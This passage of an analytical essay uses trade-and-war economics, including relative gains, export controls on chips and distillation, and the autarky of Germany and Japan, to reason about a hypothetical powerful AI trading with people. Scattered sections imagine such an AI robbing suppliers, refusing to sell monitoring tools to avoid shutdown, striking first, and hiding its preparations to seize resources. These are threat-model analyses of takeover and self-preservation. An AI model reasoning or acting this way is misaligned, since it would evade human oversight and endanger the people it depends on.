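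Suppose war would cost the first country 16 percent of its consumption and the second 12 percent, and η is 30. The chance of peace is 87 percent, and the first country can expect to concede something worth 2 percent of consumption. If it cuts its own cost of war to 14 percent by buying less from its rival, it can expect to concede only 1 percent, but the chance of peace falls to 75 percent.

Mayer and colleagues estimate that in the mid-1990s China was conceding the equivalent of 0.2 percent of American consumption, because it had more to lose from a war. America's advantage shrank as Americans came to rely on Chinese goods, and it had disappeared by 2015. Over the same years, war became more costly for both countries, which made a peaceful settlement more likely.

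They then simulate higher American tariffs. If the cost of importing from China rose by 25 percent, American imports from China would fall to about a third of their 2018 level. China, too, would lose less from a war, since it would have fewer American customers. The chance of settling a dispute peacefully would fall by about 3 percentage points.

As a large buyer, the United States would gain from some tariff even without any risk of war. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the best tariff for peacetime consumption raises the cost of Chinese imports by 13 percent. Including the risk of war lowers the best tariff to 8 percent if peace was secure to begin with. If war is already likely, making it less damaging matters more, so the best tariff is higher. It returns to 13 percent only if the chance of a peaceful settlement is below 0.6.

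These results come from a model and depend on the probability of peace, which nobody knows. Mayer and colleagues suggest that governments could estimate it from their own intelligence, and in the meantime they try a range of values. But whatever the exact figures, as long as a country's vulnerability restrains both sides, reducing it gets the country a better bargain at some risk to peace.

### An AI with many suppliers

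An AI that could buy chips, electricity and repairs from thousands of people and companies would resemble the country in Martin and colleagues' model whose imports from others equal 50 percent of its income. It would lose little by robbing any one supplier. It could also use copies of itself in place of suppliers, an option no country has. That option would weaken trade's restraint on the AI even if every outside supplier were essential today.

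The same formula shows how suppliers could protect one another. In the earlier example, trade with others makes war more likely only if war raises the cost of that trade by less than 2 percent. Suppose an attack on one supplier made all the others cautious, which raised the AI's costs by 5 percent. The chance of war would then be 17 percent if the AI spent 20 percent of its income on outside suppliers, but only 6 percent if it spent 50 percent. Having many suppliers would restrain the AI because it would have more trade to lose.

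Countries have rarely provided this kind of protection. Disputes had little effect on trade with outsiders, which means that most third countries kept trading with states that had used force. People might react more strongly to an AI that attacked one of them, since any of them could be next. But any supplier who broke a boycott could charge the AI a high price.

The evidence also comes mostly from countries that could hurt each other. Mayer and colleagues estimate that a war with China would have reduced US consumption by at most 14.4 percent, with lost trade accounting for only about 1.3 percentage points of that and war damage for most of the rest. An AI strong enough to win without much damage would lose little besides trade, and if it were also nearly self-sufficient, losing trade would hardly hurt it.

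The studies disagree about very unequal pairs of countries. Oneal and Russett found fewer disputes when one side was much stronger, whereas Ito found that larger economies were more likely to use force against smaller ones. Fewer disputes may mean that the weaker side gave in, because surrendering something without resisting is not counted as a dispute in the data.

Mayer and colleagues' formulas show how much people might have to concede for such a peace. Suppose a break would reduce people's consumption by 30 percent and an AI's by 2 percent, and η is 36. The chance of peace is 79 percent, but people would have to concede something worth 14 percent of their consumption. If they became less dependent, so that a break would reduce their consumption by only 26 percent, they would concede 12 percent and the chance of peace would fall to 60 percent. These figures assume that the AI would settle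 for a concession when it could take everything.

An AI would also weigh these losses differently from a government. In Ito's account, trade restrains democracies because their governments answer to voters. An AI would have no voters to answer to, but it would itself bear the loss of trade, whereas a dictator can pass the loss on to his subjects. An AI that had already calculated what it would lose in a conflict would also have less to learn than the Israeli voters did, so more trade would restrain it only by giving it more to lose.

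## Trade that strengthens a rival

Gains from trade give a party more to lose in a fight, but also more resources for fighting. If a country gains less from trade than its neighbor does, and the neighbor spends the difference on arms, the country may end up richer but less safe. It may therefore refuse a deal that would have made it richer.

### Relative gains

Relative gains are how much one party gains compared with a rival, as opposed to how much it gains in itself. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that governments have to worry about them because no higher authority protects one state from another. In his view, a state will turn down or leave an arrangement that benefits it greatly if it expects its partners to benefit more. He expressed the idea in a formula:

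U = V − k(W − V)

U is what the deal is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. Suppose country A would gain 3 from a deal and country B would gain 5. The deal is worth 3 − 2k to A, so A refuses once k exceeds 1.5. Grieco thought k was larger toward an enemy than toward an ally, but always above zero.

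Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objects that the formula allows deals that Grieco's verbal argument rules out. In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. The state should refuse according to the verbal argument, but if k is 0.7, the formula makes the deal worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state should accept. Lieshout adds that a state has to compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses. A state that a third country is about to destroy should join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. He also argues that states worry less about unequal gains when their capabilities are very different.

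### When a rival can use its gains

Grieco's formula does not explain why k should be high or low. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face rather than their preferences. A partner's larger gain matters if the partner can turn it into force without unacceptable losses.

Suppose A and B also dispute territory worth 100, which they now split equally. The deal still brings A 3 and B 5, but it also raises B's chance of winning a war from 50 to 55 percent. If a war would do 10 in damage to each side, B could expect to end up with 45 by fighting. That is less than the 50 it already has, so it can't credibly threaten war, and A keeps its 3. If a war would do only 1 in damage to each side, B could expect to end up with 54, so it can demand 54 of the territory. A wants the same things in both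 cases, but in the second it should refuse the deal, because it would lose 4 in territory to gain 3 from trade.

A can also arm in response. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argues that for this reason unequal gains should rarely prevent trade. If B spends a share s of its gain on arms and A has to match it, A is left with:

3 − 5s

A still benefits unless B spends more than 60 percent of its gain on arms. Few governments in peacetime spend close to that share of additional income on their armed forces. But A may be worse at producing military strength. If it must spend two units to offset each unit B spends on arms, the limit falls to 30 percent.

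Trade may even lead rivals to arm less. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that arm to compete for productive resources. In the model, trade gives each country less reason to arm, whatever the other does. If the two start with similar resources, both waste less on arms. If their resources are very different, trade can lead one of them to arm more, and trade may not benefit both.

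Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more states. Suppose there is a third country, C, and A compares its own gain with the average gain of its rivals. If only A and B trade, A gains 3 and its rivals gain 2.5 on average, so A should accept however high k is. If A refuses and C trades with B instead, A gains nothing and its rivals gain 4 on average.

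Even if B is the only country that A fears, refusing to trade is pointless when C would make the same deal, because B would still gain 5 and A would forgo its own 3. A refusal weakens B only if B has no other suppliers or they refuse too. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

### Security externalities

A security externality is an effect of trade on the parties' power to harm each other that private traders do not take into account. Suppose a company sells a lathe to a foreign factory for $1 million, and both profit. If the factory uses the lathe to make missile parts, the seller's country may have to spend more on air defense, but neither company pays for that.

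The political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in 1993 that a country benefits when trade strengthens its ally, because a stronger ally makes it safer. They therefore expected allies to trade more freely with each other than with outsiders. They also expected the difference to be larger when two great powers divide the world, since allies then have less opportunity to change sides. Trade data for 80 years beginning in 1905 supported both predictions.

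Long (2003) reports in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that later studies of whether allies trade more gave inconsistent results. Long suggests looking separately at defense pacts, whose members promise to fight for one another. A looser alliance gives a country less assurance that its partner's strength will help it.

The Cold War pattern is clear in dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, estimate that in 1990 countries in the same Cold War bloc traded these goods with each other as if that trade received a 40 percent subsidy. The advantage then shrank for three decades, but the war in Ukraine reversed half of the decline.

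### Rivals that went on trading

Governments often let trade with a dangerous rival continue. Liberman's (1996) *Trading with the Enemy*, which shares its title with Garfinkel and Syropoulos's paper, examined British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative gains matter little when there are several great powers. Alliances can shift, so cutting trade with one rival may not make a country safer, and economic conflict may itself turn a rival into an enemy. He also criticized earlier studies for treating policies meant to make a country richer as evidence that it feared for its security.

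Liberman's cases are good evidence that governments tolerated unequal gains, but they don't show that governments were right to do so, because the two countries in each pair ended up at war with each other.

Some countries trade even while they are fighting. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examined trade between seven pairs of countries since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on it. In a far larger sample, Martin and colleagues found that trade fell sharply after disputes, so the seven pairs may be unusual. Still, the seven pairs show that a government may tolerate trade that helps its enemy.

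Grinberg's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* explains which goods enemies continue to trade. Any product can eventually help a war effort, but some take much longer than others. Weapons, food and medical supplies matter as soon as they reach the battlefield, while the proceeds from selling semiprecious stones take years to add to military strength. A government can safely allow a sale if the war will end before the buyer can turn the gains into military strength. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first let companies sell cotton, jute and steel to Germany.

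American sanctions on Russia after 2022 followed a similar order. When officials realized that the war would last, they restricted goods related to defense production, such as engines and radio transmitters. They later added parts for civilian machinery, and after about 15 months they began to restrict raw materials such as plastics and rubber.

A country may also continue trading to protect an industry it will need later. During the First World War, Britain licensed some firms to import German hosiery needles because its textile industry could not do without them. Grinberg expects governments to give up even this kind of trade when they are fighting for survival.

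### Taxing dual-use goods

A sale can help both a rival's army and the seller's own consumers. Alekseev and Lin ask how heavily a government should tax such exports. For two countries, the part of the tax that concerns security is roughly:

tax = (w·M − D)/ε

M is the share of each dollar of exports that ends up with the rival's military, directly or through other products. D is the share that comes back to the seller's country inside imported goods, which the tax makes more expensive. The weight w is how much the government values military advantage relative to consumption, and ε measures how easily the rival can replace the good.

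In their illustration, for each dollar of American chips sold to China, 20 cents reaches the Chinese military and 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. If w is 1 and ε is 2, the ideal tax is 5 percent. If w rises to 3 because a war seems more likely, the tax is 25 percent. If ε is 10 because China can easily make its own chips, the two taxes fall to 1 and 5 percent. A government that can only allow or ban a sale will ban it once the ideal tax is high enough.

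Alekseev and Lin use the same reasoning to measure how much military use each good has. They follow a good through the supply chain and score it higher if it is hard to replace. This score accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in which goods security authorities classify as dual-use, while the share of a good sold directly to the military accounts for only 35 percent. Much of what strengthens a rival therefore reaches its army indirectly, so a seller may not know that it is supplying an army.

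They then apply a larger model to a possible war between the United States and China. They infer from US military spending that the United States values winning at 2.5 times its annual GDP, though this figure depends on uncertain assumptions about existing weapons. American export restrictions have less effect than Chinese ones if the United States acts alone, but much more if all its allies join. Reshipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. Supporting domestic industry works about five times as well, because most military production uses domestic inputs.

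### Chips, rare earths and distillation

Nvidia would profit from selling more AI chips to Chinese AI developers, and the developers would benefit from buying them. But the US Commerce Department banned exports of the most advanced chips to China in 2022 because it feared that they would strengthen the Chinese military.

The policy has changed direction several times since. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. The administration reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. House committee records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the chips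 "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many China received.

In November 2026, the department tightened the rules on data centers outside China. Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading chips could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The new rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

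A rented chip can train a model just as well as a purchased one. But the owner can cut off a renter at any time, so renting gives less lasting power than buying.

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give China less reason to build its own. Opponents answer that China will build its own chips anyway, and that an army or a rival AI developer can use the chips it buys as soon as they are running. Chinese authorities have also been wary of the trade, and in August 2025 they urged companies to avoid the H20, although many companies wanted it.

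China's most effective response has been to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. In 2025, it stopped some of them from being sold to the United States. Alekseev and Lin note that magnets made in Chengdu, China, go into both the radar of the American F-35 fighter and the seats of Tesla cars. A broad restriction therefore hurts civilian manufacturers as well as the military. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets.

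The two disputes soon became connected. When the United States allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets. Each government had restricted an input the other could not quickly replace, and each relaxed its restriction to get the other's input back. This resembles the hold-up problem between a gear specialist and a bicycle maker, except that both sides can also use what they buy to make weapons.

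A company that sells access to an AI model can strengthen a rival without exporting any hardware, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a customer can also use distillation to build a competing model, which developers' terms of service often forbid. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models this way. In April 2025, the House committee on competition with China said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had done so.

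Suppose a developer sells ten million answers for one cent each. It earns $100,000, and a customer who trains a model on the answers might save $20 million in research and computing. The developer would refuse the sale if it knew how the answers would be used, but the customer looks much like any other heavy user. Refusing also does little good if another company sells answers that are nearly as useful.

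### Trade between people and an AI

A trade between people and an AI could also benefit both while shifting power from one to the other. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, people exchange computing time for a vaccine. The vaccine makes people healthier, but the AI can immediately use the computing time to run more copies of itself, improve its software or look for weaknesses in people's computer systems. By Grinberg's reasoning, computing power is among the riskiest things to trade to an AI, because the AI can quickly turn it into other kinds of power. Money is safer only if people control what the AI can buy with it.

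Buying an AI's work can shift power too. A hospital that has an AI design all its treatments gets better treatments, but its own researchers get less practice. After ten years, the hospital would find it much harder to do without the AI, so the AI could demand more for the same work.

People could spend part of their gains on monitoring and defense, as Morrow expects states to do. This works only if their gains cover the defense they need. Suppose people gain 3 units from a deal and an AI gains 5, but people need ten units to offset each unit the AI spends on gaining power. People would be worse off if the AI spent more than 6 percent of its gain on power.

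Individual sellers would have little reason to consider this. A company that sold chips to an AI would receive the full price, while everyone would share the danger. If its competitors were willing to sell, the company would lose the sale by refusing, and the AI would be no weaker. Controls on such sales would need agreement from nearly every country that makes advanced chips, and would have to cover rentals as well as purchases.

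An AI might also turn down profitable deals. It could refuse to sell people better tools for monitoring AIs, at any price, if it feared they would use the tools to shut it down. Lieshout's point about unequal states suggests this fear would be strongest while the two sides were closely matched. An AI that people could no longer threaten would have little reason to care how much they gained.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people and an AI might each strike first out of fear of the other. A large sale of computing power could cause this by suddenly shifting the balance of power, as in Powell's account of commitment problems.

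Selling computing power in small amounts would slow the shift in power, and renting it out would let people cut off the supply if the AI became dangerous. But an AI that relied on rented computers would have a reason to build its own, since people could cut it off.

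## Why Germany and Japan turned to self-sufficiency between the wars

By the 1920s, Germany and Japan were industrial countries that exported manufactured goods and imported much of their raw material. In the 1930s, both gave up some of the gains from that trade because rivals could cut off their imports in a war. Both then attacked other countries, partly to secure supplies of their own.

### The blockade of Germany

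Britain and its allies blockaded Germany from 1914 to 1919. They tried to keep out munitions, raw materials and eventually food, and they pressed neutral countries to sell Germany less. By 1918, German imports had fallen to a fifth of their prewar volume, according to Alan Kramer's encyclopedia article *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2020). Kramer writes that between 478,500 and 800,000 civilians died from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition. The historian Nicholas Mulder attributes 300,000 to 400,000 German deaths to malnutrition that the blockade made worse, according to Tocqueville21's *Book Forum* (2022).

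The blockade caused only part of this hunger. Germany had also sent farm workers and horses to the army and used nitrogen for explosives instead of fertilizer. Mulder thinks the blockade played only a supporting role in Germany's defeat. Harrison (2023), reviewing his book in *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon*, objects that Mulder does not adequately separate the blockade's effects from those of combat and mobilization. But officials on both sides believed the blockade had won the war, and governments planned for the next one on that basis.

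Japan had fought on the Allied side and suffered no blockade, but a group of its officers concluded that future wars would be long and that a country dependent on others for war materials would lose. They thought Japan would be secure only if it could supply itself. *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2018) draws on the historian Michael Barnhart's account of these "total war" officers.

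### Closed markets

Until the Depression, trade and foreign loans served both countries well. Between 1921 and 1931, Germany received 27 billion marks in private American loans, more than the 19.1 billion it had to pay in war reparations, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War*. American lending began to dry up in late 1928. In June 1930, the Smoot–Hawley Act raised American tariffs on thousands of goods. Britain followed in 1932 with a general tariff and imperial preference (lower duties on goods from its empire). Germany had lost its colonies in the First World War, and Japan's were much smaller than Britain's. Japan also lost much of its income from silk when American demand collapsed, and in 1934 Britain limited sales of Japanese textiles in its colonies.

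Raw materials became cheaper. The average price Germany paid for iron ore fell from 18.6 marks a tonne in 1929 to 8.8 in 1935. Germany's immediate difficulty was earning enough foreign currency to buy it.

### Rationed trade in Germany

In the summer of 1931, foreign investors withdrew their deposits from German banks, and the central bank lost much of its gold and foreign currency. The government responded by controlling who could exchange marks for foreign money, as Donges (2024) recounts in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, also became economics minister in 1934 and introduced his New Plan, which favored imports of strategic materials over consumer goods. The government made bilateral deals that needed little foreign currency, such as trading German coal for Swedish iron ore, but Germany often had to sell its exports below the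 world price.

Bilateral trade could also give Germany power over weaker partners. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that trade can strengthen a country by bringing in supplies its army needs, and that it also gives the country influence over any partner that depends on the trade.

Suppose Germany's total trade is worth 1,000 and Bulgaria's is worth 20, and they trade 10 with each other. Ending that trade would disrupt 1 percent of Germany's trade but half of Bulgaria's. By Hirschman's reasoning, Germany might even benefit from paying Bulgarian farmers more than anyone else would, because the farmers would then lose more if Germany stopped buying. A more powerful country can threaten to take away its partner's gains from trade. Germany was in the weaker position when it relied on American capital or on sea routes that the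 British navy could close.

### Fuel, rubber and poor ore

Hitler decided that Germany should make what it could not safely import. In a secret memorandum of August 1936, published as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*, he ordered that Germany complete its domestic fuel production within 18 months and organize mass production of synthetic rubber. The memorandum became the basis of the Four-Year Plan, which was to make the army and the economy ready for war. Hitler still expected conquest to be necessary. He described these measures as temporary relief and wrote that the lasting solution was more living space and new sources of food and raw materials.

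The chemical company IG Farben made gasoline by combining coal with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The process used enormous amounts of energy, and both synthetic gasoline and synthetic rubber cost several times as much as the imported products. Hitler called the cost irrelevant, arguing that Germany lacked the foreign currency to buy cheap tires and was better off making expensive ones.

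The extra cost of a domestic tire is like an insurance premium. Suppose an imported tire costs 10 marks and a German one 30, and going without a tire would cost the user 200. Paying the extra 20 marks makes sense if the chance of losing access to imports is above 10 percent. A government planning a war makes that chance much higher, so its own plans can make expensive domestic production worthwhile.

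Germany was also partly responsible for its currency shortage. It kept the mark's official value after Britain and the United States had let their currencies fall, which made German exports expensive. Rearmament then used materials and labor that could have produced goods to sell abroad.

The program did not make Germany self-sufficient in iron ore. By Hitler's figures, German ore contained 26 percent iron and Swedish ore 45 percent. Steel companies had little interest in mining such poor ore, so in 1937 the government set up its own company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring. But rearmament increased the demand for steel so much that ore imports still grew.

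| German iron ore imports | 1929 | 1933 | 1935 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million tonnes | 17.0 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 21.9 |
| Marks per tonne | 18.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Share of all imports | 2.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

More than half of the iron ore in 1938 came from Sweden, much of it through the Norwegian port of Narvik and across waters where British ships could attack. When fighting in Norway interrupted these shipments in 1940, domestic ore filled the gap. Germany then gained the mines of Lorraine by conquering France. *Preparing for the Next Blockade* (2022) examines other metals, which Germany imported mainly from overseas, and finds that careful preparation did more than captured supplies to keep Germany from running out. The self-sufficiency program therefore did much to prepare Germany for a blockade, but it could not fully replace trade and did nothing to weaken the coalition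 that eventually defeated Germany.

Germany was still furthest from self-sufficiency in food and oil. After Hitler and Stalin signed their pact in August 1939, the Soviet Union became a major supplier. In 1940, it provided 34 percent of Germany's imported oil and 74 percent of its imported phosphates, which were needed for fertilizer. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. He wanted to own these resources instead of depending on an enemy to sell them. Shortly before the war, he had told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine for its food, so that an enemy could not starve Germany again.

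### Japan's search for raw materials

Japan's industrial output grew by an average of 6.7 percent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 percent in the United States. Japan's need for raw materials grew too. On the eve of the war, it produced 16.7 percent of the iron ore it used, 40.6 percent of the aluminum and 20.2 percent of the crude oil. The United States supplied two-thirds of Japan's oil in 1936. By 1941, about 80 percent of Japan's oil imports came from the United States, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*.

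Japanese officers seized Manchuria in 1931 on the pretext of a railway explosion they had staged. The region had coal and iron, but Japan found little oil there. The full-scale war with China that began in 1937 used up fuel and metal that Japan had to buy from the West, so Japan's expansion increased the dependence it was meant to reduce. The war also made Western governments more suspicious of Japan and more willing to help China.

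In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder describes how pressure on Japan grew. In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt began asking American companies to voluntarily limit certain sales to Japan. The United States let its trade treaty with Japan lapse in January 1940, and later that year it restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal. Britain's empire was also keeping more of its raw materials for the war against Germany, which made Japan even more dependent on the United States.

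Japan tried to buy the oil it needed, asking the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, for privileged access to their supply. Mulder says Japan might have obtained as much as 60 percent of the colony's output, enough for its basic needs, but it demanded too much. The talks failed on June 17, 1941 (Takshashila Institution, *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor*, 2025). By then the Dutch government was in exile in London and had little freedom to act against British and American wishes.

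On July 2, 1941, Japan's leaders decided to advance into Southeast Asia even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina later that month, the United States froze Japan's assets. Roosevelt had not intended to stop all oil sales, but his officials applied the freeze so strictly that sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch joined in, and Japan lost 88 percent of its imported oil. A document held by JACAR, a Japanese government archive, records that in September Japan's war minister told students to economize because of the embargo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

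The embargo was largely a response to conquests that the planners who wanted self-sufficiency had recommended, but they took it as proof that they had been right about the danger of relying on trade. To escape the embargo, Japan had to seize Southeast Asia, which meant fighting its former suppliers. Planners had calculated that Japan could supply itself with every major strategic material except nickel if it controlled Southeast Asia, China and Manchuria.

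### Expected trade and present trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders respond more to the trade they expect in the future than to the trade they have now. In his example, a country has a GDP of 100 without trade and 110 with it. If it specializes and its partner then stops trading, its GDP falls to 85. The country therefore depends on trade for 25 units, because it would lose the 10 it had gained and another 15 from no longer being set up to supply itself. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of the book and Copeland's reply.

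If q is the chance that trade continues, the country can expect:

expected GDP = 110q + 85(1 − q) = 85 + 25q

Suppose going to war would leave the country with 92 on average, after costs. If q is 0.8, trade is worth 105 and the country prefers peace. If q is 0.2, trade is worth only 90 and the country prefers war. Its GDP today is 110 in both cases, so measuring current trade would not reveal the difference.

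Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the fall to 85 is temporary, since a country can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals may have grown to 120 or 130 by then. Japan's leaders knew they might eventually recover from an oil embargo, but they expected the United States and the Soviet Union to pull ahead in the meantime. This answer works best for countries that fear attack, since a country without dangerous neighbors could wait to recover.

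Shea also asks why Japan attacked only after it had lost its oil, if expectations were what mattered. Copeland replies that Japan was still negotiating to restore the trade until late November 1941 and chose war once it gave up hope. He thinks Roosevelt refused a deal because Japan would have used American oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was barely holding out against Germany.

Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that Copeland chose periods that ended in crises or wars. This leaves out rivals that kept trading peacefully, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Copeland claims that his theory fits 86.7 percent of cases, but because of how he chose them, that figure doesn't measure how often fear of losing trade leads to war.

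### Growing richer but easier to blockade

Germany and Japan were both rising between the wars. Germany's economy grew from 31 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 43 percent in 1938, and Japan's from 15 percent to 23 percent in 1940. Powell's account of commitment problems explains why a declining country might attack a rising one, but not why a rising country might attack. Bonfatti and O'Rourke explain that with a model in which an army needs raw materials and the stronger country can blockade the weaker one.

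Suppose the weaker country's industrial capacity grows from 60 to 90 while the stronger one's grows from 100 to 110. If each puts all its capacity into arms and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined arms, the weaker country's chance rises from 38 to 45 percent. Now suppose the weaker country's domestic raw materials are enough for only 40 units of arms at first and 30 later, as its workers move from mining to industry. Under a blockade, its chance falls from 29 to 21 percent. Since it expects to be blockaded in any war, it may attack early even though its industry is growing faster than its rival's.

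In this model, the weaker country may also invade a region rich in raw materials, even if it knows this will bring the stronger country into the war. The stronger country can sometimes keep the peace by giving up its ability to blockade, but only if its rival is not catching up too quickly. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think the model fits Japan best, but they don't claim it explains the war by itself, since it leaves out honor, racial prejudice and over-optimism.

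Monteiro and Debs compare the problem to hold-up between firms. A powerful country cannot promise never to use its control over markets and materials to demand better terms, so a weaker one invests less. Suppose an investment of I produces 20√I. A country that kept everything it produced would invest 100 and make 200, a net gain of 100. If it expected to keep only half, it would invest 25, and the total net gain would be 75. If it expected to keep a fifth, it would invest 4, and the total net gain would be 36. The weaker the country, the less it expects to keep and the more potential gain is lost in peacetime. If that loss is greater than the losses from fighting, the two sides may go to war.

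In April 1939, Roosevelt offered Hitler talks on freer trade if he would promise not to attack a list of more than thirty countries. Monteiro and Debs point out that nothing would have bound the United States to generous terms later, but Hitler rejected the condition itself. He wanted both access to resources and the freedom to conquer his neighbors.

### Ideology and domestic politics

The timing supports historians who put more weight on what Germany's leaders believed. In the 1920s, before the Smoot–Hawley tariff, imperial preference or the currency crisis, Hitler set out his plan to conquer land in the east. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Adam Tooze argues that Hitler refused to accept a modest place for Germany in a world economy led by Britain and the United States, and wanted an eastern empire large enough to compete with America. Other German leaders might have answered the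 same trade barriers with devaluation and new trade agreements. The Depression still mattered because it helped bring Hitler to power and made his case against relying on foreign trade more persuasive.

The sanctions that the League of Nations imposed on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia also strengthened the case for autarky in Germany. The sanctions failed to stop Italy, but Mulder reports that German military planners met within weeks of their introduction to discuss how to withstand similar measures.

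Japan's decision to go to war depended partly on which leaders had survived political violence. Military extremists assassinated a prime minister in 1932 and, in 1936, a finance minister who had tried to restrain army spending. Fordham argues that such pressures left leaders so committed to Japan's standing as a great power that they would fight a war many of them expected to lose. Copeland considers domestic politics much less important. In Barnhart's account, which lies between these two, the officers' fear of blockade was reasonable, but their influence over policy depended on the army's power within Japan.

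Threats to cut off trade sometimes restrain a government. Harrison notes that they worked against Yugoslavia and Greece between the wars and against Spain in 1940. None of these countries could easily have seized the supplies it needed, whereas Japan had a strong navy and was within reach of the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Fear of a cutoff probably explains the timing and direction of Japan's attack better than it explains Germany's decision to conquer Eastern Europe.

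An AI that relied on people for chips, electricity and permission to run could also be cut off. If it expected to lose access soon, even very profitable trade might not keep it from trying to seize what it needed. People might then see it building its own power stations as preparation for an attack and restrict it further, much as embargoes followed Japan's conquests. But Japan had an army, an empire and stored oil when the embargo began, while people could shut down a dependent AI before it had time to respond. The AI would therefore have more reason than Japan did to hide its preparations, and people would have a better chance of stopping it if they noticed. The AI also might not value national greatness or even its own survival. And it might buy enough machinery to become self-sufficient without conquering anyone, in which case the danger to people would come after it no longer needed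 to trade.
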